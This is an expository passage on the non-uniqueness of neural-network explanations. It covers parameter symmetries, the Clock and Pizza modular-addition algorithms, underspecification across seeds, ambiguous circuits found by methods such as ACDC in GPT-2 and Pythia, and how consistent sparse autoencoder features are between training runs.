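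Fixed weights, like gauge fixing, select one of many equivalent arrangements of the neurons. Gauge fixing never changes a model's predictions, but large fixed weights restrict what a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network cannot approximate certain functions well when the trained changes are small relative to the fixed weights.

### Comparing representations

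A layer represents an input as the list of its neurons' outputs. Theiss and colleagues note that many scores for comparing representations use only the inner products between the lists for different inputs. These scores do not depend on the order of the neurons or on any rotation of the representation, so they do not require matching neurons between networks. But they can change even when the network's function stays the same.

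The network σ(x) + σ(−x) represents the inputs 1 and −1 as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a third neuron that always outputs 10 and has an outgoing weight of zero changes these representations to (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). Their similarity is about 0.99, although the network still computes |x|.

Theiss and colleagues demonstrate the problem using networks that solve XOR. Inner products can be nearly uncorrelated between two networks that compute exactly the same function, and highly correlated between two that compute different functions. They also give conditions under which choosing the weights with the smallest norm makes the inner products unique. In the example above, weight decay would remove the unused neuron.

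If two models have the same outputs, a theorem in Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, limits how their final-layer representations can differ. Suppose each model represents an input x by d numbers h(x), then computes its output scores as Λh(x), where Λ has one row per possible output. If the models give the same scores for every input, then

Λ₁h₁(x) = Λ₂h₂(x).

If Λ₂ has rank d, we can solve for h₂ to get h₂(x) = Bh₁(x), where B is the same matrix for every x. If Λ₁ also has rank d, we can recover h₁ from h₂ in the same way. If the vectors h₁(x) also span all d dimensions, B is invertible and unique. When the final layer has biases, the two representations may also differ by a constant shift, so the map between them is affine.

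Language models turn their scores into probabilities with a softmax. If only the probabilities need to match, we can also add the same vector to every row of Λ, as in multi-class logistic regression.

Under these conditions, a linear formula can recover the same properties equally well from either model's final layer. Researchers often use such formulas, called linear probes, to test what a layer represents. The meaning of a single coordinate does not carry over between models, and neither do lengths or angles. If B multiplies the first coordinate by 10, a score based on inner products may indicate that the representations differ greatly, even though a linear probe can recover the same information from both.

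The theorem does not cover earlier layers, and separately trained language models rarely have identical outputs. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which the error depends on the readout matrix. If the readout multiplies some direction by 0.01, two representations can differ by 1 in that direction while their scores differ by only 0.01. In an experiment, they transferred safety monitors from one 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen, to another, Mistral, without any labelled examples for Mistral.

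Ordinary training runs often share broad structure but differ in detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four training runs of a small language model using maps that group tokens by how parts of the model respond to changes in the data. All four maps had a similar overall shape, including a "fin" made of spacing tokens. But in only two of the runs, some tokens broke away from the main body as the fin developed.

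### Two ways to add on a clock face

To compare the algorithms that networks learn, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out what each network does. The standard example is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 12, this is the way we add hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

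In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. Each network learned a vector for each number, and in many networks these vectors formed circles. On each circle, the number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. These networks usually contain several circles with different frequencies.

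Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described an algorithm, later called the Clock, that adds the angles of the two numbers. It uses identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.

This requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which an attention layer can do. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

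Zhong and colleagues found a different algorithm, the Pizza, in networks whose attention was constant and so could not multiply. It starts by averaging the two vectors, which gives the point

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network determines which line a given pair's midpoint is on. On a 12-hour clock face, with angles measured from 12 o'clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of 1.

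To double the angle, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. ReLU neurons can compute this because |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). The final score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor, the length of the averaged vector, is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, as do 2 and 8, so a single circle cannot distinguish their sums. The networks avoid this problem by combining several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, and a Clock network's was 100 per cent.

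Gradient symmetricity, one of two measures used to tell the algorithms apart, compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the vectors matters, so the two responses are equal. In the Clock algorithm, the response to one vector depends on the other.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, shows whether the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the score's average spread among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score, as in the Pizza, and higher if it does not.

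| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention (Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks appeared to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

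Many networks used neither in a recognisable form. By the study's strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks learned circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

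The networks do something similar with frequencies. With p = 59 and frequency 17, numbers 7 apart are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than 2 × 59. The wrong answer c + 7 therefore scores 0.994, close to the correct answer c, which scores 1. But at frequency 3, c + 7 scores −0.62, so adding each candidate's scores across the two frequencies clearly separates c from c + 7. McCracken and colleagues call this scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, because each frequency picks out a group of neighbouring candidates rather than an exact remainder.

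They also prove that this requires few frequencies. For p = 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that every other answer scores less than nine-tenths as much as the correct one. For p = 5,900, nine are enough. In experiments on Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as predicted. First-layer neurons in all three types closely followed the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency.

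Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of transformer do not even differ in their first-layer representations. They assume that the input to each first-layer neuron has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that vary between neurons. If φ = ψ, we can rewrite this as

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

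All the neurons with one frequency then depend on two numbers, the coordinates of the summed vectors. Over all pairs (a, b), these coordinates fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which describe a torus (the surface of a ring). Adding the coordinates for a to those for b projects the torus onto the disc.

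Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. At the frequency they examined in each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the first-layer neurons' inputs, and these inputs formed the same disc in both networks. A network without attention, which received the two vectors side by side, formed a torus instead. Across hundreds of training runs, the shifts in networks with standard attention and those with constant attention had very similar distributions, though the small difference was statistically significant.

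They conclude from this that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their theorem supports this only for first-layer neurons that fit the formula, and it does not imply that the networks' outputs are identical. The measurements of 0.85 and 0.17 still describe a real difference in how the correct answer's score depends on a − b.

The form of the output is not enough to determine what happens inside the network either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained with several learning rules. This means their output scores hardly depend on a − b, which matches the Clock formula. But a network whose first layer forms a torus can also produce such scores.

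The same paper warns against identifying a network's algorithm by how much of the output a formula explains. The Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in an artificial Pizza network's scores, and the Pizza formula explains the same share for an artificial Clock network. The Pizza formula has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which averages about 2/π and whose square averages ½, so the shared fraction is (2/π)²/½ ≈ 0.81.

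Even two networks with the same algorithm and frequency can have different weights. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) prove in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that the best arrangement of the final layer's weight vectors is equally spaced around a circle, provided the vectors lie in a plane and satisfy further assumptions about how they align with the data. This arrangement is unique only up to rotation, so different runs can end with the vectors rotated by different amounts.

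Whether the networks with standard and constant attention are the same therefore depends on what we compare:

| What we compare | Same or different? |
|---|---|
| Weights | different |
| Answer to every sum | same |
| How the correct score depends on a − b | different |
| First-layer geometry at one frequency | same disc |
| General scheme | same: combine a few frequencies |

Any two accurate networks count as the same if we describe them only as "adding modulo 59". More specific descriptions are useful if they make predictions we can test. The Pizza algorithm predicts which sums a network will get wrong if we keep only one of its circular embeddings, and the approximate Chinese remainder theorem predicts how many frequencies a network will need.

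### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In modular addition, researchers can check every possible input. For most tasks they can test only a sample, usually from the same source as the training data, and networks that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs. For example, the functions σ(x) + kσ(x − 1), discussed in an earlier section, are identical between 0 and 1 for all values of k but differ beyond 1. Reordering or rescaling neurons cannot remove such differences, because the functions themselves differ.

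Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. They showed that models from different training runs can score equally well on ordinary test data but behave very differently in real-world use.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives an example from speech recognition. Six runs with different seeds had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of volunteers' recordings, the range was 8.57 points. A run's error rate on LibriSpeech did not predict its error rate on Common Voice. With a model about four times as large and three seeds, the range was 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

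The seed also affected measures of fairness between groups of speakers. One measure of how unequal error rates were across accents varied between runs mostly in line with overall accuracy, and adjusting for accuracy left only 4 per cent of the variance. The corresponding measure for gender was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so choosing the most accurate run would not reliably give the smallest gender gap.

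Training many networks and keeping the one that does best on a single test is unreliable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often a verifier can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer. The results varied greatly between networks trained with different random seeds. Networks trained on handwritten digits that did well on one test set also tended to do well on another. For networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars, the correlation between results on different test sets was as low as 0.31, so a network that seemed unusually robust may just have suited the first set of images.

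## Does one trained network have one correct explanation?

Several incompatible explanations of how a network performs a task may pass the same tests, even when its weights are held fixed so that random seeds and parameter symmetries no longer matter. Méloux and colleagues tested explanations exhaustively in very small networks and almost never found just one. Language models are far too large for an exhaustive search, but circuit-finding methods also return different answers for the same behaviour in them. Some of these differences arise because the network contains redundant parts, and others come from the search method.

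### How to test an explanation

A network's computation graph has a node for each neuron or larger component, and an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A circuit is a part of this graph that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. To test a circuit, we ablate the rest of the network, either removing the other parts or overwriting their values. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues measure this by the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

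A circuit shows only where in the network a computation happens. To explain what the circuit computes, an analyst must also assign meanings to its neurons, for example by reading high activations as 1 and low ones as 0. Such a reading is consistent if applying the proposed algorithm to the values assigned to a neuron's inputs gives the value assigned to the neuron itself.

Analysts can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables. They then test causal alignment by intervening on matching parts of the algorithm and the network and comparing the results. For example, one algorithm for XOR computes OR and NAND (NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1), and outputs 1 if both results are 1. If we think a certain neuron holds the value of OR, we can test this as follows:

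1. Run the network on the input (0, 0) and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the network on (1, 0), but overwrite the neuron with the recorded activation.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. OR becomes 0 while NAND stays 1, so the output changes from 1 to 0.
4. Check whether the network's output also changes to 0.

This is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to test.

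### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that made no errors. Each of these had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map the algorithms' variables onto neurons. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, counting nested variants only once. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the tests did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

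A second XOR network shows where the many readings come from. It had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings, and the study lists all 24 readings of one circuit. The first neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. To read the neuron as a binary variable, we must divide these activations into two groups. A boundary at −0.003 separates (1, 1) from the other inputs, which makes the neuron a NAND gate. A boundary at 0.321 separates (0, 0) from the others, which makes it a NOR gate. In 12 of the readings this neuron computes NAND and its neighbour computes NOR, and in the other 12 their roles are reversed. We could avoid the choice by treating each neuron as a count of the inputs that are 1, but the study allowed only binary variables.

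Some of the explanations in these counts differ less than others. In the second network, four of the 56 XOR formulas the study considered had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. One of the four formulas combines NAND and OR, and another combines AND and NOR. These two become the same formula if we swap 0 and 1 in both intermediate values, and their mappings use the same neurons. Merging them would still leave more than one explanation, because either of two neurons could represent OR.

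The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the team found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading.

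Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates learned in parallel rose to four, and did not change significantly beyond that. This fits the study's hypothesis that a network with more to compute would use a smaller part of its structure for each task.

Other changes to the training made less difference. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms, but not the number of mappings for each one. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations that fitted them.

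Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons, and they could enumerate circuits only in the small final part. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each forms a valid circuit for the full network when combined with all of the earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209. The ambiguity therefore also occurs with real images, although this test does not measure how much the wide layers add to it.

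Most of the counts are too low. In the experiments on network size, the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the components, and no reading spread a logic gate over several neurons. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Some researchers reply that an explanation needs to be useful but not unique.

### Two pathways, either of which is enough

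One source of ambiguity is overdetermination, where a system has several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The output always equals X, and either copy alone would be enough to produce this output.

The table shows what each possible circuit predicts if we set all the nodes outside it to 0. A circuit cannot respond to a change in a node that it does not include.

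| Nodes in the circuit | Output with no intervention | Output if we set A to 1 | Output if we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | X | 1 | X |
| B | X | X | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| *Full network* | X | 1 | 1 |

With no intervention, pathway A alone, pathway B alone, and the two together each match the full network perfectly. If we prefer the smallest circuits, we eliminate the one that includes both pathways and are left with A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B does not change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

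Interventions on single nodes resolve the ambiguity. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every test. These are interchange interventions, because A and B would both be 1 if X were 1.

Setting the nodes to 0 would also work. With A at 0, the full network still outputs X through B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0, which is wrong when X is 1. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. The full network's output stays the same in both tests, so an analyst who looks only at that output might conclude that neither node matters. The ablation value also affects which circuits seem faithful. If we set the missing nodes to 1 instead of 0, the circuits with one node always output 1, and only the circuit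 with both nodes matches the network.

In a large network, we do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not guarantee a unique explanation either, since all 159 mappings in the XOR network had it.

The two-pathway example also shows how redundancy can make a search method unstable. Suppose a method visits the nodes in turn and deletes any node whose removal leaves the output unchanged. If it starts with A, it deletes A and must then keep B, whereas if it starts with B, it keeps A. This arbitrary choice arises only because the network has two sufficient pathways.

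Searches can also disagree because of estimation error, such as when a small sample of inputs makes an irrelevant edge look important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this problem from non-identifiability. More data reduces estimation error, but no number of ordinary runs would let us choose between A and B. To find out which problem we have, we need to check whether the different circuits can substitute for each other.

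### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran such a check on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, a model should predict D. The researchers grouped tokens into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training data, then tested each band separately and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They searched for a circuit three times per model and condition, drawing new tokens each time, which gave 75 circuits.

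The search method, ACDC, goes through the graph's edges one by one. It overwrites each edge's signal with the signal from a corrupted input, in which random tokens replace the repeated A B C. If this barely changes the model's output probabilities, ACDC removes the edge.

Circuits from the same token-frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, although they had at first seemed to specialise in rare or common tokens. Makou and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The difference was similarly small in the other models, but statistically reliable in all five.

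The edges that seemed specific to one band were useful for all of them. Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five bands, the common core, and added those that appeared in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. Their remaining advantage on their own band was no longer significant when the researchers overwrote the missing edges with average values instead of values from corrupted inputs. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three bands closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the common core and the full circuits.

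Most of the apparent specialisation was noise in the discovery method. When Makou and colleagues ran the search three times within a band, 87 to 93 per cent of the band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three circuits. Edges that appeared in every condition were much more stable, with 57 to 82 per cent of them appearing in all three circuits.

Some of the unstable edges are useful but redundant, since different selections of edges can evidently do the same job. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of a band's edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet circuits worked about as well on data from another search as on data from their own, with a ratio of accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

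Individual circuits were not fully interchangeable across bands, though. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the more common tokens, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were slightly larger, which may explain the difference. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly, but in four of the five models those from the more common bands transferred better.

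A failure to find specialised mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy the token that followed the query earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of pairs. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. In these models, the same tests found differences in both structure and function.

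Depending on the model, the tests could miss an advantage of less than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band. They also treated each component as a whole, so they would not detect specialisation among the features inside it.

The study also found that a circuit can look faithful because of connections that are not part of it. Many evaluations of faithfulness keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. For the core common to all conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

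### Every subset of twelve neurons

Testing every subset of a small group of neurons in a language model avoids search noise. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 4,096 subsets. The study responds to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a large model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons.

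Yavuz used similar two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He first ran the model on the intermediate question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" (Simba), then copied the activations of the 12 selected neurons from that run into the run on the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

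The full group was rarely needed to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Of the questions where the full group changed the answer, 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it.

Disjoint subsets that changed the answer were more common when the model's confidence was lower. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and the intermediate one. Of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, 13 had such subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

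This is to be expected because the neurons' effects were nearly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons can change the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. Whether the answer has two separate causes therefore depends on the margin, even when each neuron's effect stays the same.

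This redundancy is real, since no search method chose between the subsets, but it is weaker than in the two-pathway example. Each subset can push the model away from its answer, which does not show that either could produce the correct answer alone. The result also covers only the 12 neurons Yavuz selected in advance, and other groups of neurons might have given different counts.

Copying the selected neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by a median of 85 to 92 per cent. Part of the effect was therefore general disruption, so the neurons do not simply carry the intermediate answer.

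Another experiment shows that the usual comparison with random neurons can be misleading. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a smaller Qwen model lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons affected the answer but carried no detectable information about which country the question was about.

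### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They worked mainly with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "After Alice and Bob sat down, Bob passed the salt to", the model should assign a higher probability to "Alice" than to "Bob".

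Their search learns which of about 32,500 edges to keep and sets the rest to zero. It rewards a circuit for performing the task with few edges and for being one the model can't perform the task without. After it finds one circuit, it penalises reusing that circuit's edges. The first circuit they report has 1,158 edges and the second has 1,289. Both always rank the correct name above the alternative, yet they share only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46.

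On eight other sets of grammar and programming prompts, Chen and colleagues again found pairs of circuits with accuracies of 91 to 100 per cent. The circuits in each pair overlapped by only 5.1 to 11.0 per cent. When they ran the search 20 times on the name task, the circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent, but of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in every circuit. They argue that noise cannot explain these differences, because every run found an accurate circuit.

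Almost all the edges vary between circuits, but the 11 common edges alone perform the task with over 90 per cent accuracy. Three of them reach 86.7 per cent on their own. These three form a path from the input through the first block of neurons and one late attention head to the output.

Chen and colleagues then removed these three edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 or 99.9 per cent, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Testing edges only one at a time would therefore miss how much the model depends on the group. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task until they split the prompts into two sets by the order of the names.

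Other results from the same study show how much the outcome depends on the method:

- ACDC gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer. Under interchange ablation, 174 edges appeared in every run and 608 in at least one.
- EAP, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.
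- Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, gave circuits that overlapped by as little as 6.4 per cent when they only had to favour the correct name. When they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent.

The visiting order and the names have nothing to do with how the model performs the task, so these first two results show that the methods are unstable. The Edge Pruning result differs because the two versions use different standards for a valid circuit. Many circuits can choose correctly between two names, but fewer can reproduce all the model's probabilities.

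### A counting argument for alternative circuits

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, circuits with little overlap can give the same answers. The proof assumes that, for a given prompt, each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores. Suppose two circuits add nearly the same total on every prompt, and each circuit's scores differ from the full model's by less than half the gap between the full model's two highest scores. These differences are too small to change which answer scores highest, so both circuits give the same answers as the full model.

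The argument that two circuits can share few edges and still have nearly the same total effect on a score uses the pigeonhole principle. Suppose a circuit keeps 5 of 20 edges, and each edge changes the score by at most 1. The total change lies between −5 and 5, so rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves 101 possible values. There are 15,504 such circuits, so at least 154 of them must have the same rounded total. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one, so if enough circuits share a total, at least two of them must have little overlap.

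The guarantee weakens as we add prompts. With two prompts, there are 101² = 10,201 possible pairs of totals, still fewer than the number of circuits. With three there are more than a million, and two circuits no longer have to match. In general, for circuits of s edges chosen from E, the argument requires

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where C(E, s) is the number of such circuits, B is the largest effect of an edge on a score, δ is the rounding step, D is the number of scores across all prompts, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof counts each attention head or block of neurons as one edge, which gives GPT-2's small version 156 edges and fewer than 2^156 circuits of any one size. The right side is at least 2^D, so the condition must fail once D reaches 156. The finer graph in the experiments would leave more room.

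The pigeonhole step also shows only that two circuits agree with each other; their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption. The proof helps explain how different circuits could have the same effect, but the evidence that accurate ones exist in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

### What remains after we remove a circuit

If two separate pathways can each produce a behaviour in the intact network, removing one should leave the behaviour in place. We can check this by comparing a circuit's accuracy with that of everything outside it:

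| Network and circuit | Circuit alone | Everything else alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-pathway example, node A | 100% | 100% |
| Four larger Pythia models, copying (average accuracy of circuits) | 88–96% | at most 0.4% |
| GPT-2, first name circuit | 100% | 46.2% |
| GPT-2, second name circuit | 100% | 45.8% |

In Pythia, nothing outside a circuit can perform the copying task, so the redundancy Makou and colleagues found is best understood as many ways to select edges from one mechanism, not as several complete mechanisms.

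The GPT-2 result is more surprising. Without the first circuit, the model does no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two names. But it still has 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and that circuit was perfect when run alone. Either the 96 missing edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the roughly 30,000 edges outside it are disabled. Chen and colleagues say that both circuits are active during normal operation, but their accuracy figures show only that each can perform the task in isolation. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would disable the model, so it was unlikely to select one of two independent pathways.

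In earlier work on GPT-2, published in 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found clearer evidence of redundancy in the same task. They identified attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed. The backups do little while the main heads are working, so an explanation of the model can leave them out unless it must also predict what happens when components are removed.

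## Do feature and weight decompositions come out the same twice?

The circuits in the previous section consist of a network's own parts, such as neurons and attention heads. Other methods train a second model to break the network's activations or weights into new pieces, in the hope that each piece has one understandable role. Like the network's own training, this second run has a non-convex loss, starting weights and a random seed, so a different seed may give a different explanation of the same network. For sparse autoencoders, the most popular of these methods, reported agreement between seeds ranges from over 90 per cent of features to almost none.

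### Sparse autoencoders and their loss

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations in terms of features that are meant to be more specific. Let h be the list of d activations for one token. The autoencoder computes a code z with F entries, where F is usually much larger than d, and then a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

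Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. An entry of the code is a latent, and a latent with its direction is what researchers call a feature. In the original version σ is the ReLU, and training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|z₁| + … + |z_F|).

As in the lasso, the penalty sets most entries to zero. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of each code, setting the rest to zero.

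The autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, so reordering its latents doesn't change the function it computes. Training usually fixes the length of every direction at 1, so the directions can't be rescaled.

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can have several codes. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also 1.41 times the third. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 allows both codes, and its reconstruction loss is the same for each. The absolute-value penalty is smaller for the code that uses the third direction, because 1.41 is less than 1 + 1.

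### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two autoencoders, once by their encoder weights and once by their dictionary directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even shared latents can differ noticeably.

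For one feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared only 30 per cent of their latents. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each shared 42 per cent. The two Pythia dictionaries were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differed only because of their starting weights.

New features kept appearing in further runs. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A clear description of a feature is therefore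 weak evidence that it would appear in another run.

### Why other studies report more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that high consistency is achievable, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This score is the average cosine similarity between paired directions, not the percentage of features that are shared. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7, but if 60 per cent had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.55, the average would still be about 0.80 and only 60 per cent would pass.

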